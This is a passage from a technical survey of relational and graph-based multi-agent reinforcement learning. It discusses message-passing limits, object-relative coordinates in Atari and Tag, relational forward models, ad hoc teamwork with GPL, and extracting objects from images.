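Memory helps only once something has made the agents' experiences differ. In Drone Scatter, drones that sampled their actions could remember what they had done and then behave differently. With four of the five methods tested, they spread out more than drones that took their most likely action. A policy with memory is equivariant over whole histories, so two agents in equivalent positions may act differently if their histories differ. Agents can also break the symmetry by acting in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, but this takes one round per agent and someone must decide the order.

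### What messages cannot distinguish or deliver

Message passing can also fail to distinguish teams that are connected differently. Every agent has two neighbours in a ring of eight, and the same is true in two separate rings of four. Unless the agents have identifiers or other distinguishing features, an ordinary graph network gives every agent the same output in both cases, however many rounds of messages it uses.

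Morris and colleagues built a task, Box Pushing, in which message passing cannot tell two starting arrangements apart. Robots start attached either to one large box or to two small ones. Four robots can move a small box with ordinary pushes, but a large box needs eight robots using a stronger push. Attached robots cannot see what is around them and can communicate only with adjacent robots. Making a quarter of the observation random raised the average share of boxes cleared for all six communication methods. The largest gain was from 60% to 96%, and the smallest was about one percentage point. Robots with memory could also get around the problem by alternating the two kinds of push. On the standard predator–prey and traffic tasks, extra expressiveness brought no consistent benefit. MARC's graph is less likely to make different arrangements indistinguishable because it links almost all entities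 directly and labels the links with directions.

Distance is another limit, because each round of messages crosses only one edge. If agents can message only their neighbours, four rounds can carry information from one end of a row of five agents to the other, but a row of ten needs nine. Adding rounds can also make generalisation worse. Yehudai and colleagues found that deeper networks transferred less well to larger graphs. Each extra layer takes in more of the neighbourhood, which makes unfamiliar patterns more likely.

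Multi-agent evidence on this trade-off is scarce. Morris and colleagues gave every method four rounds of messages, so their results do not show how performance depends on the number of rounds. The limit hardly affects a graph as densely linked as MARC's, but it should matter more in mazes and on railways, where relevant links follow long paths.

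## How much of the gain comes from relative positions?

A relational graph splits the scene into entities, makes them share weights, and records their relative positions. But relative positions do not require a graph. Subtracting the agent's own position from every other position takes one line of code and works with any network. Some of the gains that researchers credit to relations may therefore come from this change of coordinates.

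Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested the use of relative positions separately from the choice of network. Their method, ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor), gives every object's coordinates relative to one chosen object, the anchor. In most of their games, the anchor is the object the agent controls.

### Subtracting the anchor

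If the anchor has position p₀ and velocity v₀, ORCA replaces the position and velocity of object i with

pᵢ′ = R(pᵢ − p₀) and vᵢ′ = R(vᵢ − v₀)

R rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. For anchors without a meaningful heading, such as a ball, ORCA only subtracts p₀ and does not rotate. Shifting the whole scene adds the same amount to pᵢ and p₀, so the shift cancels.

The new coordinates also keep the displacement between any two objects, even if neither is the anchor:

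pᵢ′ − pⱼ′ = R(pᵢ − p₀) − R(pⱼ − p₀) = R(pᵢ − pⱼ)

In the foraging scene, suppose agent 2 at (4, 2) is the anchor. Agent 3's coordinates change from (8, 5) to (4, 3), and the fruit's change from (7, 6) to (3, 4). The fruit's position minus agent 3's is still (−1, 1). This difference also determines MARC's relations between them: the fruit is to the left of the agent, above it and adjacent to it, but not aligned with it. Eight anchored positions therefore contain all the spatial information in the 116 labelled edges of MARC's graph, and distances as well.

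Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that a graph with displacements on its edges would be just as unaffected by shifts. They prefer ORCA because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of objects, and because someone has to decide how to encode and combine them. The first reason is weak for their own network, ORBiT (Object-Relative inductive-Bias Transformer), because its self-attention also compares every pair of objects. ORBiT therefore saves more design work than computation. It passes the anchored objects through three self-attention blocks, averages the results, and uses linear layers to choose an action and estimate its value.

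### Coordinates and architecture in Atari

The main experiment used 13 Atari games, with five training runs per method. Derstroff and colleagues trained two versions each of a transformer and a dense network, one with absolute coordinates and one with ORCA. The table gives human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Each figure averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate it.

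| Network | Absolute coordinates | Relative to the player |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Dense network | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A convolutional network that saw only the screen scored 0.69, better than either the dense network or the transformer with absolute coordinates. Splitting the scene into objects therefore did not help by itself. Neither did self-attention, since the transformer did worse than the dense network until the coordinates were made relative.

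The transformer gained much more from the change. This may be because a dense network receives all positions at once, so its first layer can subtract the player's position from an object's. A transformer encodes each object separately, and an object's vector has no information about the player until attention adds it.

But the transformer's final lead depends on a few games. In Asterix, it averaged 213,542 points with relative coordinates, against 1,265 for the dense network. The dense network with relative coordinates had the higher average in eight of the 13 games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Tennis, and tied in one. Relative coordinates helped in more games, raising average scores in 11 for the transformer and nine for the dense network.

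The trained agents then played changed versions of the games without further training. One test shifted the whole scene on the screen, another shuffled the list of objects, and a third changed the games themselves, for example by altering gravity or hiding the opponent. The table shows how much of their original performance the agents lost.

| Change | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative | Dense, absolute | Dense, relative |
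|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene shifted | 50% | about 1% | 44% | 5% |
| Object list shuffled | about 0% | about 0% | 85–93% | 85–93% |
| Game modified | 30% | 4% | 62% | 7% |

Relative coordinates protect against shifts and an architecture that ignores order protects against shuffling, so neither can replace the other. The near-zero losses under shifting are expected, because a network with relative coordinates receives exactly the same input before and after the shift. The small losses that remain come from randomness in the games.

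The modified games are more informative, because the theory does not predict their results. In Pong, hiding the opponent's paddle reduced the scores of both networks with absolute coordinates from 18 to about −20, but did not reduce the scores of the networks with relative coordinates. Shift invariance cannot explain this difference, because hiding a paddle does not shift the scene. The networks with relative coordinates may have learned to depend more on the ball and less on the opponent.

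Relative coordinates did not help with every change. On a different level of Ms. Pac-Man, the transformer's score fell from 2,449 to 214 and the dense network's from 3,643 to 241. Averages over ten games don't show this failure, which matters if relative coordinates are meant to help a policy generalise to new layouts.

### The choice of anchor

For a more controlled test, Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag. The player steers around a square arena with two fixed landmarks and tries to catch a moving target among five distractors, which look and move like the target but have a different type. Everything that moves has a heading, so ORCA rotates the scene to match the anchor's heading and corrects for the anchor's motion. The table gives the number of catches in 500 steps.

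| Coordinates | Transformer | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Relative to the player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |

When positions were measured relative to the player, the dense network almost matched the transformer, so nearly all of the improvement in Tag came from using relative coordinates.

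Receiving the displacement between player and target directly helped the networks. Shift invariance does not explain the gain, because all four anchors provide it and preserve every displacement between objects, yet their rows range from 0.7 to 22.4 catches. Coordinates relative to a landmark differ from absolute ones mainly by a constant, and they worked about as badly. The networks could in principle have computed the displacement by subtracting one position from another, but they did not learn to do this well enough in three million training steps. The rotation probably helped too, because an agent that steers by turning needs to know the target's direction relative to its own heading. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

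This result weakens the argument that anchored coordinates make a graph unnecessary. In cooperative foraging, an agent has to know whether a teammate has reached a fruit, which depends on the displacement between the teammate and the fruit. Coordinates anchored on the agent do not give that displacement directly, so the network has to subtract one position from the other, as the landmark-anchored networks in Tag had to. A graph with displacements on its edges would include the displacement between every pair of entities, without requiring a choice of anchor. Derstroff and colleagues did not test a scene graph, so nobody knows whether one would beat ORBiT on such a task.

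The Tag experiments also tested new numbers of objects. After training with five distractors, ORBiT caught the target 21.9 times with none, 22.1 times with one and 22.5 times with ten. The dense network could not run with ten because it had only nine slots for objects. This is an easy kind of zero-shot generalisation to more entities, because the player should ignore distractors however many there are, whereas additional teammates usually change what an agent should do.

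The third test bed was simulated table football. Each side controls four rods that carry eleven figures, and the agents learned by playing against themselves. No figure is an obvious anchor, so Derstroff and colleagues used the ball. They matched each of five ORBiT agents against each of five agents from every other method, for 50,000 goals per comparison. Against ORBiT, the same transformer with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals, and a dense network scored 330. The dense network also beat the transformer with absolute coordinates, which scored 3,895 goals against it.

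The transformer's success here clearly depended on relative coordinates. We cannot tell whether the transformer itself was needed, because no dense network received relative coordinates. The dense network also had different inputs, consisting of the positions and speeds of the rods and the position of the ball, not divided into separate objects. Although two sides compete, one policy moves all four rods on each side, so the game does not test coordination between agents that see and act separately.

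All three test beds are two-dimensional and assume that the objects' exact positions are known. A person also had to choose the anchor for each game, and the results on Tag show how much a bad choice can hurt performance. In a team, the choice is often easier because each agent can use itself as the anchor, but the simulator then has to produce a separate description of the scene for each agent.

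### Tests with several agents

Derstroff and colleagues cite multi-agent work as a precedent for relative coordinates, in particular *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shang, Espeholt and colleagues, 2021). That paper uses "agent-centric" in a different sense. Its networks still received maps of the whole field, but it added an attention module that connects the agents and an extra training objective that makes each agent's representation predict where that agent will be next. In simulated football and a game called Cleanup, agents with these additions learned faster and cooperated in more complex ways, over three training runs. The results support organising a network around agents, but they do not show that changing the coordinates helps.

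Relative coordinates are already common in the particle environments and in grid windows centred on the agent. The rival explanation, that the gain comes from relative positions, therefore matters most in games where agents see the whole grid in absolute coordinates, as in MARC's experiments.

*Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance* (McClellan, Haghani and colleagues, 2024) tests the role of geometry by comparing an ordinary graph network with one whose movement actions rotate and reflect with the scene. In SMACv2, the revised StarCraft benchmark, the symmetric network won 40% of battles with one army type after about 1.25 million steps. The ordinary graph network needed 5 million, and a dense network levelled off at about 30%. With another army type, only the symmetric network reached 40% within 10 million steps. The graph therefore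 helped somewhat, and adding the symmetry made learning about four times as fast with the first army type. The added symmetry covered rotations and reflections, but not shifts in position.

Experiments with LEGO, the architecture whose coordinates turn with each agent, show both factors in more detail. Wang and colleagues trained agents to cover landmarks from starting positions on the left side of the arena, then tested them without further training from starting positions on the right side and from anywhere in the arena. Scores closer to zero are better.

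| Method | Left (training) | Right | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, flat network | −50.7 | −72.7 | −70.9 |
| MAPPO with local coordinates | −39.3 | −40.3 | −42.1 |
| SEGNN, symmetric graph network | −45.3 | −49.2 | −44.7 |
| LEGO, local coordinates and graph encoders | −21.4 | −20.2 | −22.0 |

With local coordinates alone, the flat network's performance barely depended on where it started. Adding graph encoders roughly halved the remaining penalty in all three columns, including the training one. In this test, then, the generalisation came from the coordinates, while the graph encoders improved the policy overall. The comparison is incomplete because Wang and colleagues report no graph-only version for these starting positions.

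Using relative positions does not by itself explain the improvement from local coordinates. The flat network already received the relative positions of the other entities, and the only absolute position in its input was the agent's own. Local coordinates removed that position and also rotated and mirrored the scene, which matters here because starting on the right is a mirror image of starting on the left.

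In a harder game, three pursuers chase two faster evaders around obstacles that block their view. The flat network with local coordinates and the version with only graph encoders both stayed near zero reward, while the full method learned to trap the evaders. The rewards are hard to compare precisely because both teams were learning at once, but they suggest that local coordinates and graph encoders were both needed.

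### What MARC's attention variant received

Utke and colleagues suggest that the MARC ablation with plain graph attention did much worse than MARC because attention without spatial relations may be too weak a bias for the task. But the ablation also received absolute coordinates, whereas MARC's graph held only relative positions. Given the evidence above, the difference in coordinates may also explain some of the gap.

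A transformer with absolute coordinates scored half as much as the same transformer with relative coordinates in Atari, and less than a tenth as much in Tag. A difference in coordinates could therefore explain much or all of the gap between MARC and its attention variant. It may not, because the tasks and algorithms differ, and the attention agents in Box-World succeeded with absolute coordinates after very long training.

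The type of attention is a further complication. In the variant, the score that entity i gives entity j is

LeakyReLU(q·Wzᵢ + k·Wzⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the entities' features, and W, q and k are learned. LeakyReLU is an increasing function, so the entity with the largest k·Wzⱼ gets the highest score from everyone. With absolute coordinates, an attention head of this kind cannot make each agent focus on the fruit nearest to it, because all agents rank the fruits in the same order. If the coordinates were relative to the agent whose critic is being computed, k·Wzⱼ could reflect how close each fruit is to that agent. The self-attention in ORBiT multiplies queries by keys and does not have this limitation.

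R-GAT, which uses attention but keeps MARC's labelled edges, performed as well as the R-GCN, so attention itself was not the problem. Testing whether the relation types matter would require giving the plain attention network positions relative to each critic's own agent. Giving a dense critic the same relative positions would show whether the critic needs to treat entities separately. Utke and colleagues report neither experiment, so the relative positions could also explain MARC's lead over methods with flat observations.

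MARC's gain cannot come entirely from accurate relative positions, because its graph omits distances. If a dense critic with exact displacements learned more slowly than MARC, that would be good evidence that coarse relations are themselves useful.

### When absolute position matters

Anchored coordinates omit the anchor's own position on the map. An agent beside a wall, a base or a road edge may need a different action from one in open space, even if the objects around both agents are arranged identically.

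Derstroff and colleagues suspect that this made Pong harder, because ORBiT scored 13 while the transformer with absolute coordinates scored 18. But the dense network scored 18 with either kind of coordinates, so missing information cannot fully explain ORBiT's lower score.

An agent can recover its lost absolute position from a fixed object. If a delivery point is always at (0, 0) and an agent sees it at (−6, −3) relative to itself, the agent must be at (6, 3). The goals in table football can serve this purpose. Tag's landmarks could too, but ORBiT hardly used them, since it still made 21.9 catches without them. This method works only if the agent sees a landmark or remembers where one was.

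Designers can also add the agent's absolute coordinates to an otherwise relative description. The flat network in Wang and colleagues' experiment received this kind of input, and its penalty rose by more than 40% when agents started on the other side. A network that receives the agent's absolute position may learn behaviour that works only in the places the agent visited during training.

McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025), in *PEnGUiN*, let the network learn how much absolute position to use. Each entity receives

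mᵢ = α Σⱼ mᵢⱼ + (1 − α) Σⱼ nᵢⱼ

The messages mᵢⱼ depend on the distance between two entities, and the messages nᵢⱼ depend on their raw coordinates. A small network sets α between 0 and 1 according to the entity's position and type. The network is fully symmetric under rotations and reflections when α is 1, and is an ordinary graph network when α is 0.

McClellan and colleagues tested this in the particle environments, with ten training runs per method. Fully symmetric networks did well in the original tasks. The researchers then penalised agents for entering the upper right quarter of the arena. The arrangement of the entities did not reveal this zone, and the symmetric networks performed much worse. The ordinary graph network's performance declined less, but the mixed network did best. It also learned lower values of α in the penalised quarter than elsewhere. Setting α by hand, to 0 in the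 half of the arena that contained the zone and to 1 in the rest, made learning faster still.

The same happened when the agents' readings of landmark positions were off by a constant amount. In another version, decoys moved at random while the real goals stayed in fixed places, as a base would. The mixed network also did better there and in two driving tasks where the road edges break the symmetry.

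McClellan, Haghani and colleagues had given a different reason for not building in shift symmetry. If an agent moves 10 units to the right, a network equivariant to shifts also adds 10 to its action, which pushes the agent further right. This objection applies only when actions shift with the scene, so it does not apply to ORCA, where a shift leaves the action unchanged. A penalty zone is a more serious difficulty for ORCA, because the agent cannot detect it unless the designer includes the zone, or some fixed landmark, among the entities.

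## Does a relational model help an agent predict and join other agents?

Relative coordinates give an agent its teammates' positions but not their next actions. In the grid game Stag Hunt, two agents can capture a stag only if both step on it, so an agent beside a stag must judge whether its partner is coming or has gone to pick apples. Tacchetti and colleagues built Relational Forward Models (RFMs) to predict such choices. At each step, an RFM takes a graph of the game as input and outputs a probability for every action of every agent.

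### From a graph of the game to the next action

The graph's nodes are the agents and objects. Each node has features for position, type and state (such as whether a stag is available), and agent nodes also include the agent's last action. Edges run from every object to every agent and between agents, but none lead to objects. With two agents, three stags and twelve apples, the Stag Hunt graph has 17 nodes and 15 × 2 + 2 = 32 edges, compared with 272 if every ordered pair of nodes had an edge. The edges have no labels such as "left of", so the network must infer spatial relations from the positions.

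Three graph networks process this graph in turn, using the update equations described earlier. The first computes a message along each edge. The second is recurrent and keeps a separate memory for each node, each edge and the whole scene, so it can retain how an agent has been moving relative to a particular stag. The third passes messages again and turns each agent's vector into action probabilities.

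Tacchetti and colleagues first trained agents by reinforcement learning in three games, with positions randomised in every episode. In Cooperative Navigation, two agents on a 6×6 grid earn a reward whenever they cover both target tiles. In the Coin Game, agents gain points for collecting coins of two colours and lose points for collecting a third. Each agent knows only one of the two good colours and has to infer the other from what its partner collects. In Stag Hunt, agents receive a reward of 5 for an apple and 10 for a stag.

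They then recorded 500,000 episodes of the trained agents and used supervised learning to train the RFM to predict the recorded actions. This method requires no access to the agents' networks. The score was the average number of steps before the model mispredicted any agent's action, which magnifies small differences in accuracy. If a model predicts each of two agents correctly 90% of the time, independently, it averages 4.3 steps before an error in a long episode. At 95% accuracy, it averages 9.3.

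### Two rival predictors

*Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that infers the graph instead of receiving it. An encoder learns to assign an edge type to each pair of objects from their trajectories, and a decoder learns to predict their motion with a separate network for each type. The decoder has to predict ten steps ahead because, over a single step, it could do almost as well by ignoring the edges and assuming constant speed.

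With five simulated particles, some joined by springs, this method (NRI) identified 99.9% of the edges without being shown the right answers. With charged particles that attract or repel each other, it identified 82.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its prediction error for the charged particles ten steps ahead was 0.0032, close to the 0.0030 of a model given the true graph. Distant particles hardly influence each other, so mistakes about their edges barely affect its predictions. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a model has found the right relations.

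*VAIN* (Hoshen, 2017) computes one message and one short attention vector aᵢ per agent. The weight between two agents is proportional to exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²), so agents with similar attention vectors exchange more information. VAIN correctly predicted which chess piece would move next 30.1% of the time, compared with 28.3% for a network that computed a separate message for every pair of pieces and 21.6% for a flat network. When predicting footballers' positions up to four seconds ahead, VAIN had an average error of 1.03 metres, compared with 1.04 for a version that weighted all players equally and 1.08 for a network that ignored the other players. Information about the other players therefore reduced the error by about five centimetres, only one of which came from attention.

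In Cooperative Navigation, the RFM, NRI, VAIN and the simpler baselines all scored about the same. In the other two games, the RFM beat NRI and VAIN, while a version of it without relations and a flat recurrent network did worst. Tacchetti and colleagues suspect that inferring a graph is unsuitable when the importance of a relation emerges over time. NRI learns one fixed edge type per pair, which suits objects connected by springs better than a game in which a stag disappears and returns. VAIN's lack of memory does not fully explain its lower scores, because an RFM without memory also beat it in Stag Hunt.

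The two weakest baselines don't establish Tacchetti and colleagues' conclusion that relations account for most of the predictive power in these games. The version without relations had edges only from each node to itself, so information about apples and stags could reach an agent's node only through the vector for the whole scene. Its failure shows that agents respond to their surroundings, but not that a network has to represent them as relations. The flat network received every entity's features, but its recurrent layer had only 32 units for the whole game. The RFM had 32 for each node, each edge and the scene, or 50 × 32 = 1,600 in Stag Hunt. A flat network with a comparable number of units would have been a fairer test.

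### Does a large message mean influence?

The RFM adds up the messages that arrive at an agent. A longer message vector changes the sum more, so its length might measure how strongly one entity affects another. The design does not guarantee this, because two large messages can cancel each other out and later layers can discard part of a message.

In Stag Hunt, the measure described agents' behaviour well. The objects with the largest messages best predicted where an agent would move next. A stag's message grew when the stag became available and shrank after its capture. The messages between the two agents were larger just before they captured a stag than just after. Collecting apples, which an agent can do alone, had no such effect. The messages between agents also grew as apples became scarce (correlation −0.39), with the number of apples accounting for about 15% of the variation in message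 size.

All of this is correlational. Suppose a stag appears between two agents and both walk towards it, each ignoring the other. Their movements are correlated, so a predictor can use either the stag or the other agent as its clue. If it uses the other agent, the message between them is large although neither influences the other. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, faces the same problem. It measures influence by how much one driver's action changes the prediction for another. To interpret this score causally, it assumes that, given what the second driver observes and an inferred context, nothing else links the first driver's action to the second's response. The first driver's actions must also vary enough in the data. *InfluenceField* (2026) similarly notes that attention weights have no causal meaning unless training involves interventions.

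Tacchetti and colleagues also wanted to know whether a teammate helps or hinders. They trained an RFM to predict how much reward each agent would collect in the rest of the episode, and compared its estimates with and without the edges between agents:

Δ = R̂(with edges) − R̂(without edges)

Half of the training graphs lacked these edges, so graphs without them were not a new kind of input for the network. A positive Δ means the teammate's current state is better for the agent than the model would otherwise predict. Δ was positive around the time of a stag capture and highest just before it.

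Comparing the model's estimates with and without edges answers a narrower question than whether the agent is better off with a teammate. In an invented example, an agent beside a stag can expect 30 points if its partner is near and 20 if the partner is far away, and both are equally likely. Without the edges, the model predicts the average, 25. When the partner is far away, the difference between the two estimates is Δ = 20 − 25 = −5, so the partner counts as a hindrance even if the agent would earn only 15 with no partner. The estimate without edges may also still reflect some information about the partner, because the scene vector in the general equations can pass information from one agent to another.

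Causal evidence requires changing what an agent does and observing the consequences. *MACIE* (2025) replaces one agent's actions with baseline actions, uses a learned causal model to simulate how the other agents respond, and compares the outcomes. In a game like Stag Hunt, researchers could instead replay the episode from the same state with the real agents, without a learned model. Changing one agent at a time can still miss effects. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that a road user may affect a driver indirectly through others, and that removing several neighbours together can matter even when removing any one of them seems to make no difference.

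### Agents that carry their own predictor

To test whether predictions help agents learn, Tacchetti and colleagues gave each learning agent its own RFM and trained the RFM alongside the agent's policy. The agent receives the predictions as an extra layer on its view of the grid. If the RFM predicts that a partner will move down with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3, the cell below the partner gets the value 0.7 and the cell above it gets 0.3.

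Each learner joined a team of fully trained experts. In two-player Stag Hunt, learners with an RFM scored above 25 after about 600,000 steps, while ordinary learners needed about a million. With four players, the figures were about 500,000 and a million. In Cooperative Navigation, ordinary learners also needed twice as many steps. In the Coin Game, learners with an RFM seemed to become better at working out the unknown good colour from their partner's behaviour.

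These results show that agents learned faster beside trained partners, but they do not show transfer to new ones. The learners practised with the experts throughout, and no test paired them with partners who behaved differently. It is also unclear how much the relations contributed. Tacchetti and colleagues stress that the RFM added no information, because ordinary learners could also see the whole arena. But the RFM received the scene already divided into objects, and it gave the learner a second training signal from the partners' actions. The experiment did not include an agent with a flat predictor, which would also have had that signal.

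### Teammates who come and go

In ad hoc teamwork, one agent, the learner, has to cooperate with teammates it does not control and has not trained with as a team. In the open version, teammates also enter and leave during an episode. In the changes of team size discussed earlier, by contrast, all the agents had learned together or shared a policy. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) proposes graph-based policy learning (GPL), which has three parts.

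The first part of GPL infers what kind of teammate each agent is. A recurrent network takes in each agent's features over time and summarises the agent's behaviour in a "type" vector. GPL deletes a teammate's vector when it leaves and adds a vector when a new teammate arrives. The types need no labels because the network learns from the errors of the other two parts. The second part, built on the RFM, uses the type vectors to predict the probability of each teammate's actions.

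The third part estimates the learner's future reward for any combination of actions by the whole team. It uses a coordination graph, which splits this value into terms for single agents and for pairs:

Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

The same two networks compute the terms for every agent and every pair, so the number of agents can change. The learner does not know what its teammates will do, so it averages these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities of their actions, and picks the action with the highest average.

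Suppose the learner and a teammate stand next to a fruit that they can only load together. The pair term is 1 if both load and 0 otherwise, and walking to another fruit is worth 0.5. If the teammate's earlier behaviour suggests it is of a type that loads with probability 0.8, loading has an expected value of 0.8, so the learner should try it. If that behaviour suggests a probability of 0.3, the learner should walk to the other fruit.

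The split also makes the average practical to compute. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but only 10 × 5 + 45 × 25 = 1,175 single and pair values. However, the split cannot represent some joint values. Suppose three agents must load a fruit together. Because one or two agents loading achieve nothing, all the single and pair terms for loading must be zero, so their sum is still zero when all three load. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that GPL performs worse when the true value does not split in this way as the team grows.

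### Which parts of GPL helped?

Rahman and colleagues trained GPL in foraging and Wolfpack with at most three agents at a time, and tested it with up to five. In FortAttack, where defenders shoot at attackers trying to reach a fort, they trained with up to six agents across both sides and tested with up to ten. The table gives average returns over eight training runs, measured with the larger test limits. The versions in the first five rows all use Q-learning and infer types with a recurrent network.

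| Learner | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPL | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network and action predictions, no joint value | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network only | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Flat network and action predictions | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Flat network only | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| DGN, trained jointly with its own team | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |
| MADDPG, trained jointly with its own team | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |

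The joint value gives the most consistent gain. A comparison of the first two rows shows that it raised returns by 29% in foraging, 18% in Wolfpack and 75% in FortAttack. The graph network alone did better than the flat one in foraging and FortAttack but much worse in Wolfpack. The flat networks also had padded inputs, which may explain some of their lower returns.

Rahman and colleagues conclude from the training results that predicting teammates' actions helps only when combined with the joint value. The test results support this less clearly. Adding predictions to the graph network more than tripled its return in Wolfpack but lowered it slightly in foraging.

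DGN is also a graph network, but it came last in all three games. It had trained with partners that were learning alongside it, and was then tested with other kinds of teammate. Relational structure is therefore not enough to make an agent work well with unfamiliar teammates. The other learners had trained with the same kinds of teammate they met in the test, and only the limit on team size changed, so their results in the table measure transfer to larger teams of familiar types.

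To explain GPL's success, Rahman and colleagues examined FortAttack, tracking the pair value that GPL assigned to a defender shooting while an attacker was in range. Across 100 checkpoints during training, this value had a correlation of 0.85 with the learner's return. Their explanation is that the learner benefits from its teammates' experience. Because every pair uses the same network, seeing a teammate shoot an attacker also raises the estimated value of the learner shooting one. This could help a lot, since an untrained learner rarely makes a successful shot by itself.

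The mechanism could plausibly have caused the higher returns, but the correlation does not prove that it did, because any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated. The comparison with the version that lacks a joint value is better evidence because it changes the learner, but it does not separate the effect of the shared pair terms from that of the rest of the joint value.

Another experiment included unfamiliar types of teammate, in versions of foraging, Wolfpack and cooperative navigation where the learner saw only its surroundings. Rahman and colleagues extended GPL with autoencoders, networks that compress the learner's observations into a vector from which a decoder can reconstruct the hidden state. In foraging with unseen types, the two extended versions scored 0.76 and 0.80, and plain GPL scored 0.77. PPO and DVRL, two single-agent methods that do not model teammates,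 scored 0.03 and 0.07. The gap was smaller in Wolfpack, where the three GPL versions scored 21 to 24 and the other two methods scored 18 to 19.

PPO and DVRL had done about as well as GPL in training, so this is the best evidence here that modelling teammates helps an agent join new ones. Both methods lacked all of GPL's parts, so the result supports the combination rather than the graph in particular. Every method also had difficulty with new types. In cooperative navigation, the best score was 0.96 in the test with familiar types and more teammates, and 0.24 with unseen types. All the teammates kept a fixed policy while they were present, so none of the experiments tested partners who adapt to the learner.

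Later work has extended the theory and the setting. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 model that uses cooperative game theory to justify splitting the joint value over a graph, with a proof that Q-learning converges. Convergence does not guarantee that the learned values suit teammates unlike those in training. *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *PACT* (2025) deal with teams in which the designer controls several agents but not the others. PACT uses a graph network to model the interactions between the two groups. *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) prepares agents for new population sizes by varying how much attention they pay to each of the others during training.

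### World models with other agents in them

An RFM predicts actions from a description of the current state. A world model also predicts how the environment will change, so agents can practise in imagined episodes and need less real experience. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) notes that most existing world models treat other agents as part of the environment. A model for several agents must attribute each change in the scene to the agent that caused it and make coherent predictions for any combination of the agents' actions.

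*Gamma-World* (2026) predicts the future views of all players together and treats the players as interchangeable. It gives them codes that are all equally distant from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Numbering the players would place player 1 further from player 4 than from player 2, although the numbers mean nothing. All players also share an action encoder, so "move left" has the same representation whoever does it.

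The agents in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are closer to those that have an RFM. Each agent uses its own history to predict all its teammates' actions, both in imagined episodes and in the real game. The model separates teammates' actions from the rest of the prediction but does not use a graph of objects. COMET, the method in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), divides an image into objects and learns which of them an action affects, but it plans for a single agent.

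*Dreaming Of Others* proposes a world model for cooperating with unfamiliar partners, with separate parts of its internal state for the environment and the partner. The model would infer the partner's part from their behaviour so far, much as GPL infers a type, and the agent could then practise with different imagined partners. The paper reports no experiments.

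## Where do the entities and relations come from?

Most multi-agent results so far come from simulators that provide a clean list of entities. MARC, LEGO, the Relational Forward Model and GPL all receive the exact type and position of everything in view, with no entity mistaken for another. An agent that sees only images has to extract this list itself. *Semantic Tracklets* (Liu, Ren et al., 2021) noted that standard multi-agent methods assume a compact feature vector, and that few researchers had trained teams on images alone.

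Such studies are still rare. Two of them use objects, and both rely on a detector. There seems to be no multi-agent reinforcement learning study in which policies act on object vectors learned from images without labels, so the evidence on such vectors comes from single-agent studies.

### Extracting objects from an image

The best-known method that needs no labels is slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch. The method then draws K random vectors, called slots, each of which should come to describe one object. K is usually the largest number of objects an image may contain. As in self-attention, learned matrices turn each slot into a query qᵢ and each patch into a key kⱼ, but the weights are

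wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qₘ·kⱼ/√d)

where the sum runs over the slots. In ordinary attention it would run over the patches. Each patch therefore has a total weight of 1 to divide among the slots, and *Action-Slot* (2026) explains that this competition makes different slots cover different regions.

Each slot then receives a weighted average of the patches, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. The whole step repeats several times. For example, a patch of red fruit might score 1 with slot A and 0 with slot B, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Slot A takes in more red, so its score for the patch might rise to 3 in the next round. If B's score stays at 0, A's weight rises to 0.95.

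During training, a decoder turns each slot back into an image, and the combined result should match the original, as *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) describes. The loss measures how far the two differ, typically averaged over pixels, so a small ball contributes little to it even if the outcome of the game depends on the ball. According to *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023), a network cannot learn to find objects efficiently from the reward-based reinforcement learning loss alone, so that method adds a separate loss for discovering them.

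The slots are initialised randomly, so their order is arbitrary. If a flat network took the concatenated slots as input, the same fruit could appear in a different position in that input each time, so a policy that uses learned slots needs to ignore their order.

The alternative is a pretrained detector, which outputs a type and a position for every object it finds but needs labelled images for training. Liu and colleagues trained one for Google Research Football, a simulated football game, on 12,000 images from four episodes of random play. The game engine supplied the correct bounding boxes, so the method still depended on the simulator, but only while the detector was being trained.

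### Teams that see only the screen

In Liu and colleagues' system, a tracker links each detected object to one in the previous frame, preferring objects that are close and of the same type. Each agent then builds a graph of the objects nearest to it, each described by its type and position over the last four frames. A graph network with max-pooling chooses the agent's action.

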